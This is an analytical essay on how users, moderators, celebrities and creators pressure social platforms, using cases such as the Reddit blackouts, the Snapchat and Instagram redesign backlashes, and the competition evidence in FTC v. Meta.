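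A random sample would have been a better way to find out what users wanted. If Facebook had surveyed 1,000 randomly chosen users and all of them had answered, it could have estimated opinion among all users to within about 3 percentage points. The 668,872 people who chose to vote may have differed from other users, so the 88 percent result isn't a reliable estimate of what all users wanted. But Facebook would still have made the decision itself unless it had promised to follow the survey.

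### Moderators: Reddit in 2015 and 2023

Volunteer moderators set up and run Reddit's forums, called subreddits. They write the rules, remove spam and settle disputes, and for years they could close a subreddit to the public whenever they liked. A few thousand moderators could therefore make much of the site useless in an afternoon, which hundreds of millions of Facebook users could not do to Facebook.

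Moderators closed many subreddits in July 2015, after Reddit dismissed Victoria Taylor, an employee popular with them. Matias (2016), in *Going Dark*, counted 2,278 closures. The moderators wanted better communication with the company and better tools for their work, and Reddit agreed to negotiate. The chief executive, Ellen Pao, apologised and soon resigned.

Matias compared the subreddits that closed with the rest of the 52,735 active at the time. Subreddits were more likely to join the closure if they had more moderators, if their moderators had more work or riskier work, or if their moderators also took part in forums about Reddit itself. Isolated subreddits were less likely to join. In a summary for the Social Media Collective (2016), Matias added that subreddits were also less likely to join if their moderators were very active in them. These moderators were perhaps the most attached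 to their forums, which fits the criticism of Hirschman that loyalty can keep people quiet.

Matias and Steinsson both judge the protest a success, and Steinsson points to Pao's resignation. The resignation is the weaker evidence, because many users already disliked Pao for banning several abusive subreddits the month before, and she said on leaving that the board wanted faster growth than she thought possible. Taylor did not get her job back. The moderators' clearest gain was a promise of attention and tools, and making that promise required little of Reddit.

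In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would start charging outside developers for its API, which lets other software read and post to the site. Access had always been free. Peters reports in *How Reddit crushed the biggest protest in its history* that the price, revealed at the end of May, came to about $20 million a year for Apollo, an app with 1.5 million monthly users. Apollo and several other apps, which many moderators relied on to do their work, said they would have to shut down.

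On 12 June more than 7,000 subreddits closed for a protest that most had said would last 48 hours. Peters puts the peak at more than 8,000, while *Community Autonomy and Centralised Governance* (du Plessis) gives more than 9,000. Either figure is over three times the number in 2015. The chief executive, Steve Huffman, told staff that the protest had not significantly affected revenue and would pass, according to a leaked memo reported by Morris (2023). Huffman repeated the refusal in a public radio interview that week (Allyn 2023, *Reddit CEO Steve Huffman*).

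After the 48 hours, more than 5,000 subreddits stayed closed, but the moderators had not agreed on what to do next. Huffman said closed subreddits would reopen even if Reddit had to find new moderators, Fortune (2023) reported. Some moderators reopened but allowed only pictures of the comedian John Oliver. Others labelled their subreddits as adult content, which stopped Reddit from selling advertisements there, and Reddit removed some of these moderators. At the end of June, Reddit told the remaining moderators to reopen or lose their positions. The new prices took effect on 1 July.

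The moderators made a serious mistake by setting a two-day deadline for their protest. Peters reports that third-party apps cost Reddit $10 million a year in infrastructure, and the company's revenue in 2023 was $804 million, or about $2.2 million a day. If the protest had cut revenue by a tenth, two days would have cost Reddit about $440,000, which it would have recovered in just over two weeks by no longer supporting the apps for free. The protest would have had to last about 45 days to cost as much as a year of that support. One user in the discussions that du Plessis studied objected that closing for two days was "taking a break".

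Reddit was also preparing to go public and wanted AI companies to pay for the conversations they had been using to train their models, which made the API worth far more than the $10 million. But Reddit could have charged AI companies more than app developers, so the value of its data does not fully explain why it refused to bargain. The company may also have wanted people to use its own app, where it controls the advertising.

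Most ordinary users had never used the apps, which Steinsson suggests made Reddit confident that few people would leave. Huffman called the moderators "landed gentry" and proposed letting users vote them out, casting the dispute as ordinary users against an unelected elite. That picture was only partly fair, because some subreddits had polled their members and found strong support for closing.

Steinsson also argues that blackouts work best when the demand is simple, such as a change of staff. A third blackout, in 2021, fits this explanation. Moderators closed several large subreddits over the hiring of an administrator, and Reddit soon ended that person's employment. Reddit was a much bigger company by then than in 2015, so size alone cannot explain why the 2023 blackout failed. Schmitz and Samory (2025), in *From Volunteerism to Corporatization*, nevertheless see the blackouts of 2015 and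 2023 as marking a shift in power as Reddit changed from a loosely organised site into a standardised company.

The outcomes in 2015 and 2023 were more alike than "success" and "failure" suggest. In 2023 Reddit exempted apps for disabled users from the new prices and promised to make its moderation tools more accessible. Similar concessions had met the main demand in 2015. Reddit made inexpensive concessions to the moderators in both years, but in 2023 it refused their expensive demand.

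Reddit later removed the moderators' main leverage. Since October 2024 they have needed the company's permission to make a subreddit private or label it as adult content, as Tech.co's *Reddit Moderators Rebel Against a New Anti-Protest Policy* (2024) reported. According to MediaPost's *Reddit Reduces Moderators' Control Over Subreddits*, the company said it could not allow actions that deliberately caused harm. Moderators can still stop working, but readers would take longer to notice their absence than to notice a locked forum, and Reddit would have time to replace them.

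### Celebrities: Snapchat in 2018

Celebrities can draw attention to a complaint in minutes, and journalists tend to credit them when a company then gives way. The celebrity's influence is better judged by what the company already knew, when it acted and which parts of the change it reversed.

Snapchat is an app for messages and short-lived videos called Stories. In November 2017 its owner, Snap, announced a redesign that would put friends' messages and Stories on one page, to the left of the camera, ordered by an algorithm. Everything else, including posts by publishers and celebrities, would go on a separate page called Discover, to the right. Most users received the new version in early February 2018, and many found it confusing. More than 1.2 million people signed a petition asking Snap to bring back the old version.

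On 21 February the television personality Kylie Jenner asked her roughly 24 million Twitter followers whether anyone else had stopped opening Snapchat. Snap's shares fell 6 percent the next day, cutting the company's market value by about $1.3 billion. Many reports said that Jenner's post had caused the fall.

It probably contributed, but investors already had reasons to worry. A day earlier, a Citigroup analyst had advised clients to sell the shares, citing bad reviews of the redesign. Snap had already answered the petition by promising new tabs that would make Stories easier to find. The shares fell much further in May, losing about 22 percent in a day when Snap published its first-quarter results. The company's quarterly reports give these averages for daily users.

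| Quarter | Daily users (millions) |
|---|---|
| October to December 2017 | 187 |
| January to March 2018 | 191 |
| April to June 2018 | 188 |
| July to September 2018 | 186 |
| October to December 2018 | 186 |
| January to March 2019 | 190 |

Snap said that daily use in March was below the first-quarter average, so use had declined during the quarter. In the second quarter the number of daily users fell for the first time in the company's history, which Snap attributed mainly to the redesign. In May it moved friends' Stories back to the right-hand side and returned messages to chronological order. It kept friends separate from publishers, which had been the purpose of the redesign.

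The order of events suggests that Jenner amplified a problem Snap could already see. The company did not move the Stories back until more than two months after her post, by which time it had usage figures for March. The redesign can't explain the whole decline. Daily use kept falling after the partial reversal, while Instagram was gaining users with its own copy of Stories and Snapchat's Android app worked badly. Snap lost 5 million daily users, or 2.6 percent, from peak to trough. The loss was small compared with the volume of complaints, but serious for a company whose investors expected growth.

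### Celebrities: Instagram in July 2022

Four years later Jenner was involved in a faster retreat, by Meta's photo and video app, Instagram. The app was testing a version that opened to full-screen photos and videos, much like TikTok, and was showing everyone more recommended content. The photographer Tati Bruening wrote a petition asking the company to "make Instagram Instagram again", and on Monday 25 July Jenner and her sister Kim Kardashian shared its message. Jenner had 360 million followers, according to *Instagram’s CEO knows you and Kylie Jenner are not happy* (Botros, 2022).

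Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, posted a video on Tuesday defending the move towards video. By Thursday Instagram had announced that it would end the full-screen test within two weeks and temporarily show fewer recommendations. Hearing (2022), in *Instagram admits it has been feeding us too many mediocre videos*, described this as a U-turn after criticism led by Jenner.

Mosseri gave a different account in an interview for Platformer's *Instagram walks back its changes*, saying that people were frustrated with the new design and that "the usage data isn't great". The interview also covered separately four complaints that users had combined, and Instagram treated them differently.

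| Complaint | What Mosseri said about it | What Instagram did |
|---|---|---|
| The full-screen design | Users disliked it and usage was poor | Ended the test |
| More video | People had been choosing video for years | Nothing |
| Too many recommendations | Too few of them were good enough | Cut them for a time |
| Less reach for creators' posts | Creators usually blamed the wrong cause | Nothing specific |

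Jenner and Kardashian probably did not force the retreat by themselves, because Instagram made no concession on video, which was at the centre of the complaint. It dropped the design that had poor usage figures but kept the videos that people were watching. Meta said that time spent on Reels, its short videos, had grown by 30 percent in the latest quarter.

However, the data do not explain why Instagram acted that week. Mosseri had recorded Tuesday's video the night before, after noticing that the petition was spreading but before seeing the sisters' posts. The full-screen test had been running for some time, and its results can hardly have changed much in the next two days. The public argument had grown, and it is reasonable to think this hurried a decision the data already supported. Without that argument, Instagram might have quietly revised the design and continued the test.

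Public pressure may have mattered more in the decision to cut recommendations, because Mosseri cited their quality but no fall in use. The company also had an interest in saying that it followed evidence rather than famous people, and it published no figures that would let outsiders check. Its concessions were limited, since only a small percentage of users had seen the full-screen version and Mosseri said that recommendations would grow again once they improved. They later did grow.

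The two cases suggest that celebrities have limited influence. Jenner could make a company respond publicly and may have changed the timing of a decision, but neither company reversed a change that its own figures supported.

### Creators: why concentration gives bargaining power

Creators can bring a company revenue as well as publicity. Suppose a video app earns $500 million a year and one creator accounts for 2 percent of all viewing, which brings in $10 million. If the creator left, the company would lose only part of that, because most fans would watch something else on the app. If other videos filled 90 percent of the lost time, the company would lose $1 million, so that is the most it should pay to keep the creator. If they filled only half, the limit would be $5 million.

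Now suppose that twenty creators of the same size, who together account for 40 percent of viewing, threaten to leave at once. Fans of each could no longer turn to the other nineteen. If other videos filled only 60 percent of the lost time, the company would lose 16 percent of its revenue, or $80 million. If the creators bargained separately, the losses they could threaten would total only $20 million. Twenty creators can also meet and agree on terms, which millions of viewers cannot do.

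Multi-homing reduces the company's loss if the creator leaves, but it also makes the threat to leave more credible. If the creator posts the same videos on a rival app and fans already do half their viewing there, the creator brings in only $5 million on the first app, and leaving costs the company $500,000 rather than $1 million. But the creator would also keep half the audience after leaving. In the earlier game, this means multi-homing raises E, the value of exit to the user, and lowers L, the value of the user to the company.

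In 2015, the leading creators on Vine, Twitter's app for six-second videos, tried to bargain together. A small group of performers accounted for a large part of the app's viewing. The journalist Taylor Lorenz reported for the news site Mic in 2016 that eighteen of them had met Vine's representatives in Los Angeles. They offered to make twelve videos a month each if the company paid them $1.2 million apiece, dealt with harassment and made other changes to the app, and said they would leave if it didn't. Vine refused, most of them stopped posting, and in October 2016 Twitter announced that it would close the app.

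The creators had managed to act together, and their threat to leave was believable because they already had followers on YouTube, Instagram and elsewhere. But together they wanted $21.6 million from an app that had never earned much, since advertisers usually paid the performers directly. Even if they drew most of Vine's views, the app may have had too little revenue to justify the payment. The refusal probably hastened Vine's decline, but Instagram and Snapchat were already taking its users and Twitter was cutting costs, so the failed negotiation alone is unlikely to have killed it.

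In August 2025, the musicians Rhett Shull and Rick Beato noticed that some of their short YouTube videos looked oddly smooth and sharp. YouTube, which had not told the creators, confirmed that it had been experimenting with machine learning to reduce blur and noise. Shull objected that viewers might think the videos were AI-generated, and YouTube then said it was working on a way to opt out. Creators whose income depends on one platform have good reason to be polite about it. Beato had more than 5 million subscribers, and so a larger audience to withhold than Shull, but he told the BBC that YouTube was an excellent company that had changed his life.

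An opt-out is easy for a platform to grant because it applies only to the creators who ask for it. YouTube could satisfy Shull without changing anyone else's videos. A creator who wants a different ranking is asking for a larger concession, because moving one person's posts up the feed moves other people's down. Companies are therefore likely to offer leading creators money, early access or a staff contact before changing the ranking for them.

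### Do large creators speak for ordinary users?

On Snapchat, ordinary users who mainly wanted to find their friends' Stories had a different complaint from a celebrity who wanted to appear among those Stories. The redesign moved celebrities away from friends, which made Kylie Jenner seem less like somebody the user knew. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told investors in February 2018 that some users had complained about this, and replied that celebrities were not their friends. Snap's partial reversal dealt with the ordinary users' complaint but kept celebrities mostly separate from friends.

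Ordinary users and celebrities both backed the Instagram petition for more photos of friends, but celebrities such as Jenner were well placed to gain from its success. Fewer recommendations would leave more room for posts from accounts that people had chosen to follow. Mosseri told Platformer, however, that people now shared most of their personal photos in private messages and Stories rather than in the feed. If Instagram removed 15 recommended posts from every 100, and friends had few new photos to replace them, many of those places would go to the celebrities and professional creators whom people followed. Casey Newton, who interviewed Mosseri, also doubted that the sisters mainly cared about friends and family, given how much of their business ran through Instagram.

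Small creators had a reason to want the opposite. Someone with 200 followers can reach strangers only if the feed shows people posts from accounts they don't follow. Mosseri said that Instagram had served large creators well and wanted to do much better for new ones. Helping new creators would also strengthen the company in any later dispute with established ones, because a steady supply of newcomers makes each established creator easier to replace. AI-made posts could also make them easier to replace.

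Digg had faced a similar conflict before its collapse. Users accused some of its most active members of rigging votes and taking payment for links. Steinsson reports that Digg responded by giving top users' submissions less weight in its ranking. When the top users threatened to leave, the company held a video call with them and set up weekly meetings where any user could question its managers.

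## What rival platforms do to users' bargaining power

Users who complain about a feed usually have more bargaining power when they can spend their time on a rival service. But a rival can also cause the change they object to, because the company may copy whatever seems to be drawing users' time away. Facebook's owner has experienced both, first with Google+ and later with TikTok.

### Facebook and Google+ in 2011

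Google launched Google+, a social network much like Facebook, in late June 2011. Its main selling point was Circles, which let users sort contacts into groups and choose which groups saw each post. Facebook's users had complained for years that it was hard to control who saw what they shared.

On 15 July Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, emailed employees about the new competitor. She expected that profit margins might fall and that "we will no longer be able to make as many mistakes" without losing core users. *FTC v. Meta* (Hemphill, 2025), a set of slides from a later antitrust trial, quotes the email.

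Steinsson found in court documents that Facebook had discussed a plan at about the same time to stop people from removing their own tags from photos. In internal emails, an executive argued that Facebook should avoid controversy while people were comparing it with Google+, and suggested saving contentious changes until the comparisons had died down, which would only have delayed the plan.

Users had not protested, because they did not know about the plan. Few of them had left. But Google+ raised Facebook's estimate of E, the value of exit to users in the game between users and a company, and that was enough to make Facebook cautious.

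The estimate was too high. Hemphill's slides also quote May 2010 talking points for Bradley Horowitz, a leader of Google+, that described Facebook's favourite feature as "hard to copy (all my friends are there)". Millions of people opened Google+ accounts, but the measurement firm comScore found that by early 2012 visitors were spending about three minutes a month on the site, compared with six or seven hours on Facebook. Google closed the consumer version in 2019.

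As Google+ faded, Facebook became bolder in some ways. In December 2012 it abolished its user votes and began to remove a setting that let people hide from searches for their name. But it never carried out the photo-tag plan, and users can still remove their tags. A settlement with the FTC, announced in November 2011, may help to explain Facebook's restraint, since it required the company to get users' consent before overriding their privacy settings. The episode is therefore good evidence that a new rival can restrain a company for a while, but weaker evidence that the company does as it likes once the rival has gone.

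### How TikTok changed Facebook and Instagram

TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 with a feed of short videos that an algorithm picked to suit each viewer's interests, mostly regardless of whom the viewer knew. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), people were using Facebook less by 2021, and Facebook's new head, Tom Alison, attributed this mainly to TikTok. Meta copied the format, adding Reels to Instagram in 2020 and to Facebook in 2021.

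Reels are recommended content, so each one Instagram adds to a feed takes a place that a post from a followed account could have filled. Meta spent about $4 billion on Reels in 2024 and showed fewer advertisements there than elsewhere in its apps. TikTok estimated that the shift would cost Meta 6 percent of its advertising revenue in 2022. Meta accepted these costs because it was already losing users' time.

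TikTok was one of several causes the court listed, along with smartphones, faster mobile networks, better recommendation software, outdated friend lists and a growing preference for private messages. Facebook and Instagram would probably have shifted toward video without TikTok, but more slowly.

The people who moved their time to TikTok did not need to complain, and most kept their Instagram accounts. Those who wanted the old Instagram stayed and signed the petition of July 2022. Hirschman expected exit and voice both to push a firm to fix whatever had got worse. Here, partial exit to TikTok pushed Instagram towards video, while voice pushed against it.

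An invented example shows why exit was the stronger force. An app has 100 users who each spend 30 minutes a day on it. A rival offers short videos, and 40 of the users move 10 minutes a day to it, so the app loses 400 minutes. The app then adds its own short videos and wins back 6 minutes from each of the 40, or 240 in total. Another 15 users hate the change, complain loudly and cut their use by 4 minutes each, or 60 in total. The app still gains 180 minutes from the change. The 15 would have to cut their use by more than 16 minutes each, over half their time on the app, for the change to reduce total use.

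The two groups can also overlap. Someone may enjoy strangers' videos on TikTok but want Instagram for photos of friends, and so have good reason to dislike Instagram's imitation of TikTok. Meta's figures would count that person's time on TikTok as time lost to a rival, which looks like a reason to add more video to Instagram.

Copying also makes the rivals less useful to people who dislike the copied format. TikTok told Australian regulators that its videos, Meta's Reels and YouTube's Shorts were "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable". Someone who leaves Instagram to escape short videos will find them on TikTok and YouTube too. Hirschman noticed that exit does little good when all the firms in a market are getting worse in the same way.

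### How the court measured competition

Much of the evidence about TikTok's effect comes from *FTC v. Meta*. The FTC sued in December 2020, claiming that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking" (services for keeping up with friends and family) and had protected it by buying Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The agency argued that Facebook and Instagram competed only with Snapchat and MeWe, a very small service. Meta replied that it also competed with TikTok and YouTube for people's time. After a trial of more than six weeks, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025.

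The usual way to decide which products compete is to imagine one firm that controls a group of them and ask whether it could profit by raising the price by about 5 percent. Facebook and Instagram are free, so the court asked instead whether the firm could profit by making them about 5 percent worse. Suppose it adds advertisements that raise its revenue per minute by 5 percent. If users cut their time by 2 percent, total revenue rises by about 3 percent and the change is profitable. If they cut it by 7 percent, total revenue falls by about 2 percent. In that case, the services users switched to belong in the same market, because the switching made the change unprofitable.

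Nobody had run such a test on Facebook or Instagram, so the court relied on other evidence about how people spent their time. It gave most weight to an experiment by the economist John List, an expert witness for Meta. List recruited 6,000 people and recorded the time they spent on each phone app for four weeks. For the next four weeks, he paid a randomly chosen group $4 for every hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. The others received a fixed weekly sum. The group paid to cut back reduced its use by about two-thirds.

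Apart from the phone's web browser, which people use to reach many different sites, YouTube gained the most time both among people who cut back on Facebook and among those who cut back on Instagram. The next-largest gains went to Instagram and then TikTok in the Facebook group, and to Facebook and then TikTok in the Instagram group.

Popular apps would gain time even if people had kept their usual habits. List therefore divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of people's time before the payments began. An app with 10 percent of their time before and 27 percent of the freed time would score 2.7. A score of 1 would mean that the app gained time only in proportion to its earlier use.

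| App that gained time | Score when people cut back on Facebook | Score when people cut back on Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 4.0 | – |
| Facebook | – | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

An accidental outage in October 2021, which took Meta's apps offline for several hours, provided a second test. TikTok gained the most time, followed by YouTube. Snapchat, which the FTC considered Meta's closest competitor, gained less than a third as much as TikTok. Reels was still new, so the people who turned to TikTok had not been using Instagram mainly for short videos.

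When a rival platform became unavailable, people spent more time on those that remained. India banned TikTok in 2020, and nine months later Indians were spending over 60 percent more time on Facebook and 150 percent more on Instagram. In a weighted average of similar countries without a ban, Facebook use did not change and Instagram use rose by only about 25 percent. When TikTok went offline in the United States for about half a day in January 2025, Americans spent 58 to 72 percent more time on Instagram than on earlier weekends, but only 10 to 12 percent more on Facebook.

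### How much time did Meta lose?

In 2021 Meta estimated that TikTok was reducing the time active users spent on Facebook by 4 to 7 percent and on Instagram by 4 to 5 percent. Many of these users did not have TikTok, and among Facebook users who had downloaded it, the estimated reduction was 17 to 26 percent. The two Facebook estimates are consistent if about a quarter of Facebook users had TikTok at the time.

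The court thought TikTok's current effect was probably closer to the higher range, because the number of Americans using it had since risen by about 80 percent. That seems too strong, since raising the average loss of 4 to 7 percent by 80 percent gives about 7 to 13 percent, still below the figures for people who had downloaded TikTok. The true figure could be higher if each person now spends longer on TikTok, or lower because Reels won back some of the time.

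The court noted that in 2019 Meta blamed TikTok for almost a quarter of Instagram's annual loss of user time. The FTC's *Plaintiff Federal Trade Commission's Post-Trial Reply and Opposition Memorandum* (2025) pointed out that this came to 24 seconds a day, out of about 32 minutes. TikTok was taking very little time from Instagram in 2019, but Meta had reason to worry because so many people had yet to try TikTok.

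### What the measurements leave out

The experiments show where people go when they lose an app or when using it becomes much more costly, but not what they do when a feed gets slightly worse and stays that way. The FTC compared the problem to cars. Many people will take the bus if their car is in the garage for a day, but if car prices rise a little for good, they are more likely to buy a cheaper car. Their taking the bus that day would be poor evidence that buses and cars belong in one market.

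The objection is stronger for social networks than for cars. A person who gives up Facebook for four weeks can start watching TikTok immediately but cannot move a circle of friends to Snapchat. List's experiment therefore favoured rivals that work well for someone who arrives alone. The 2021 outage partly avoids this problem because everybody lost Meta's apps at once, but a few hours is too short for friends to regroup elsewhere. India's ban lasted much longer, but people lost TikTok rather than Facebook.

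The FTC also objected that List's results implied that Candy Crush, a puzzle game, was a closer substitute for Facebook than Snapchat was. This criticism is fair for the raw amounts of time, but it mostly doesn't apply to the adjusted scores. Snapchat scored 1.9 among people who cut back on Facebook, and no app outside the table scored much above 1.

The starting point is also disputed, because fifteen years of weak competition might already have made Facebook worse than it would otherwise have been. *Brief for Amici Curiae Professors of Economics in Support of Reversal* (2026) accuses the court of the "Cellophane fallacy", named after a 1956 case about du Pont, which made cellophane. A monopolist raises its price until any further increase would drive away too many customers. At that price, buyers turn to poor substitutes, which makes the market look competitive. Similarly, a company might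 fill a feed with as many advertisements as users will tolerate, then argue that it has no power over them because they would leave if it added more.

The FTC had made this argument before the ruling, through its expert witness Scott Hemphill. The court answered that the fallacy did not undermine the evidence from the outages, when the apps disappeared altogether. It also noted that people who saw no advertisements on Facebook spent only 7 percent more time there, so the number of advertisements could hardly explain losses of 17 to 26 percent to TikTok. The economists argued instead that if removing all the advertisements brings back so little use, Meta loses little by showing them, which is consistent with monopoly power. On either reading, users who complain about advertisements do not back their complaints with much exit.

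The legal question is also broader than the one facing a dissatisfied user. The FTC compared Meta to a town's only supermarket, which competes with pet shops once it starts selling pet food but is still the only place to buy groceries. The court rejected the comparison, partly because people had begun to replace time on Facebook and Instagram with TikTok before Reels existed. That is good evidence that TikTok competed for their attention, but people who want to see their friends' photos may spend an evening on TikTok without finding any. TikTok can therefore force Meta to compete for users' time without giving them a better way to see those photos.

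The ruling also concerned Meta's position in 2025 and left open whether personal social networking had been a separate market earlier. The FTC announced in January 2026 that it would appeal (Bloomberg Law, *US FTC to Appeal Court Ruling on Meta Win in Monopoly Case*, 2026). It argues that the judge should have assessed Meta's power at the time the agency sued, not at the time of the trial (Law360, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc*). In August Meta asked the appeals court to uphold the ruling (MLex, *Meta urges US appeals court to affirm win in FTC's monopolization case*, 2026). The appeal was still pending in October, when MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026) reported the agency's latest request to reinstate the case.

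### Who benefits from a rival

In Hirschman's account, customers who leave also help those who stay, because the firm responds by improving the product it sells to everyone. But a platform can treat each user differently.

Meta tracks how each person responds to advertisements and, as the District Court found, generally shows more of them to people it expects to cut their use least. The FTC described rules that reduce advertising for new users and for people who seem to be losing interest. Someone who might leave for TikTok can therefore see fewer advertisements on Instagram than someone who would never consider leaving, without either of them knowing.

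If a company can satisfy wavering users one at a time, a rival may improve the bargaining position only of the people who would use it. Loyal users get little benefit from other people's willingness to leave, because the company has less reason to make a general concession. The trial evidence for this concerns advertisements, but a company could adjust the amount of recommended content in the same way, since it already predicts how each person will respond to each post.

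### Threads and Bluesky

Unlike TikTok, which competed with Meta by offering a different kind of feed, Bluesky competed partly by offering users more control. Bluesky lets people read posts from followed accounts in chronological order, add feeds that other users have built and choose which feed opens first. Threads, Meta's app for short text posts, launched in July 2023 with a single feed that mixed followed accounts with a lot of recommended content. Many users disliked this, and within three weeks Meta added a separate feed for followed accounts, but the app kept returning people to the recommended one.

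After the US election of November 2024, Bluesky gained about a million users a day for a time and passed 20 million. Threads, which had about 275 million monthly users, then made several changes within two weeks. It introduced custom feeds that people could build around a topic or a group of accounts. Adam Mosseri, who runs Threads, announced that it would favour posts from accounts people followed and show fewer recommended posts. Threads also began testing a setting that let people choose which feed opened first.

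Users had been asking for sixteen months to see more posts from accounts they followed, so the timing suggests that Bluesky's growth prompted Meta's changes. Meta may already have been working on some of them, but custom feeds were one of Bluesky's best-known features, and Meta released its own version just as Bluesky was attracting the most attention.

Bluesky had less than a tenth as many users as Threads, but it mattered more than its size suggests because both services were trying to attract people leaving X. These people had not yet built an audience on either service, so they had little to lose by choosing the one with the better feed. Many were also moving at the same time as their contacts. An established Instagram user with a thousand followers would have been much harder to attract.

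The threat was weaker by the start of 2026. Bluesky reported that its membership had grown by more than half during 2025, to 41.2 million, but fewer people were posting each day than at the peak of November 2024. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated in January 2026 that about 141 million people a day were using Threads on their phones, compared with 125 million for X. Bluesky's membership figure includes accounts that people may have stopped using, so it is not comparable with these daily figures, but Threads was clearly far larger than Bluesky.

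Competition over user control therefore seems to work, at least for a time. Bluesky's growth probably helped Threads users get a different ranking and new settings. However, better controls did not win Bluesky most of the market. Threads could recruit from Instagram's enormous membership, and many people care more about who is on a service than about how its feed works. Meta also had to match only the features that attracted attention, and it kept control of the ranking.

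### Signs that a rival is a real threat

A rival's size is a poor guide to how much it helps users who complain about a platform. Google+ and Bluesky were much smaller than the services that reacted to them, while TikTok was enormous and did not help Instagram users who wanted fewer videos. Better guides are whether the rival offers what the complaining users want, whether those users can reach it, and whether the platform's managers respond to it.

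| Rival and dispute | Does it offer the disputed quality? | Can the complainants reach it? | Did managers respond? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google+ and control over Facebook posts, 2011 | Yes | Only in part, because their friends were on Facebook | Yes, by shelving an unpopular plan |
| TikTok and friends' photos on Instagram, 2022 | No | Yes | Yes, by adding more video |
| Bluesky and followed accounts on Threads, 2024 | Yes | Yes, especially for people leaving X | Yes, by changing the ranking and adding controls |

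Whether a rival offers the disputed quality depends on the particular feature people are complaining about. Someone who wants a chronological feed gains nothing from a rival with better video. To reach the rival, complainants need to be able to open an account and, unless they mainly read posts by strangers, find their contacts or audience there too.

Managers' responses are the hardest to observe, because internal emails seldom become public before a lawsuit. Outsiders can look for a copied feature, a sudden change in ranking or a large new investment soon after the rival starts to grow. They should also check which users the response is meant to keep. Meta spent billions of dollars responding to TikTok, which led to more of the recommended video that the Instagram petitioners had asked it to reduce.

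## When usage data contradict the complaints

In July 2022 Instagram's users complained about its full-screen design and the usage data were also poor, so the company could drop it without much argument. The choice is harder when people complain about a feature but use it more. Companies then usually go by the usage, reasoning that what people choose (which economists call revealed preference) is better evidence of what they want than what they say (stated preference). There are good reasons to think so, since complaints are easy to make and don't come from a random sample, and survey respondents may describe the person they would like to be. But a choice reveals a preference only among the options a person had, and people sometimes regret their choices.

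### Facebook's News Feed in 2006

Facebook was mainly a site for students when it launched News Feed on 5 September 2006. The new home page listed friends' recent activity, and a companion feature, Mini-Feed, listed each user's own recent activity on their profile. Friends could already see this information, but they had to visit each profile to find it. Ben Parr, a student at Northwestern University, called the feature "just too creepy, too stalker-esque" and started a protest group on Facebook, according to InternetNews' *Facebook Faithful Protest Changes*.

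The Harvard Crimson put the group at 284,000 members on 6 September and more than 744,000 by the end of the week. Facebook had about 9 million users, so roughly 8 percent had joined. Ten years later, Ruchi Sanghvi of the original News Feed team recalled that almost 10 percent of users had threatened to leave or boycott the site (Quartz, *Facebook can thank haters for the success of its news feed*). Her colleague Chris Cox remembered a protest group of more than a million (Fortune, 2016).

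Sanghvi's figure is close to the share of users who had joined Parr's group, but joining a group is a much weaker act than threatening to leave. Time pointed out that joining took less than a minute, that no significant boycott followed and that Facebook's membership kept growing every day. A few people did change their habits. The Dartmouth's *Facebook changes spark controversy* (2006) found students at one college going back to BlitzMail, the campus email system.

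Meanwhile, Adweek's *Facebook numbers booming since Feeds launch* cited estimates from the measurement firm Alexa that page views, flat for most of the year, had risen by more than 40 percent in a month. The News Feed team later said that engagement had doubled. The rise in page views is more impressive because the feed put on one page what users once had to visit many pages to see, so page views might well have fallen. In Silicon Republic's *How old do you feel now that Facebook's News Feed is 10* (2016), Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, recalled that journalists had expected them to fall.

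But the comparison had no holdout group. Students return to university in September, and Facebook opened to the general public on the 26th of that month. Adweek itself noted that use was seasonal and that the number of unique visitors had fallen between August and September. News Feed probably increased use, given how much the company's own figures moved, but nobody can say how much of the 40 percent it caused.

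Zuckerberg and his colleagues also took the growth of the protest groups as a sign that News Feed worked, because people were finding the groups when the feed told them their friends had joined. The protesters objected to what the feed spread, and had never denied that it spread news quickly. The feed also made the protest look larger than it would have been otherwise, because everyone who joined a group advertised it to all their friends.

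The company's first reply was a post by Zuckerberg that began "Calm down. Breathe. We hear you." Three days after the launch he apologised properly and announced new privacy settings. Facebook (2006) listed them in a press release. Users could now stop the feeds from reporting when they did any of the following:

- removed something from their profile, including a relationship status
- wrote on a friend's page or a discussion board
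- commented on a note or photo
- added a friend
- left a group or network

They could also hide the times of their actions in Mini-Feed. They could not turn the feeds off altogether, as Privacy International's *Facebook introduces News Feed* notes.

News Feed's creators had discussed abandoning nine months of work, but rising use gave them a reason not to. Kessler (2026) writes that before the launch, Facebook's internal data had suggested that the company was no longer growing, and that News Feed was Zuckerberg's answer. Returning to the old home page would have meant facing that problem again, which was another reason to keep News Feed.

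Facebook's managers are often said to have learned from this episode that users complain about changes they will come to like. Arrington (2006) made a similar point in *Facebook Users Revolt, Facebook Replies* the day after the launch, arguing that users would have protested against News Feed's removal if it had always existed. He was probably right about many of them. But page views measured how much people liked reading about their friends, so the rise in page views did not answer the protesters, who minded their friends reading about them. Ignoring the feed would not have helped, because everyone else would still have seen it. Someone could enjoy News Feed every day and still want to keep a break-up out of it. The privacy settings at least partly answered that complaint.

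### What Meta's experiments measured

By the time of *FTC v. Meta*, the company could use controlled experiments instead of comparing one month with the next. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia relied on several such experiments when it considered whether Meta had made Facebook and Instagram worse.

| What Meta changed | What happened to use |
|---|---|
| Showed some Facebook users 20% more content from friends | Time spent hardly changed |
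| Showed others 20% less content from friends | Time spent hardly changed |
| Gave most Instagram users Reels and withheld them from a control group | Users with Reels spent almost 50% more time, opened the app over 10% more and were about 5% less likely to stop using it |
| Removed advertisements for a small group on Facebook | The group spent 7% more time |

In Meta's surveys, users regularly said they wanted to see more from their friends. The court compared these answers with the results of the first experiment and concluded that users' behavior did not match what they said.

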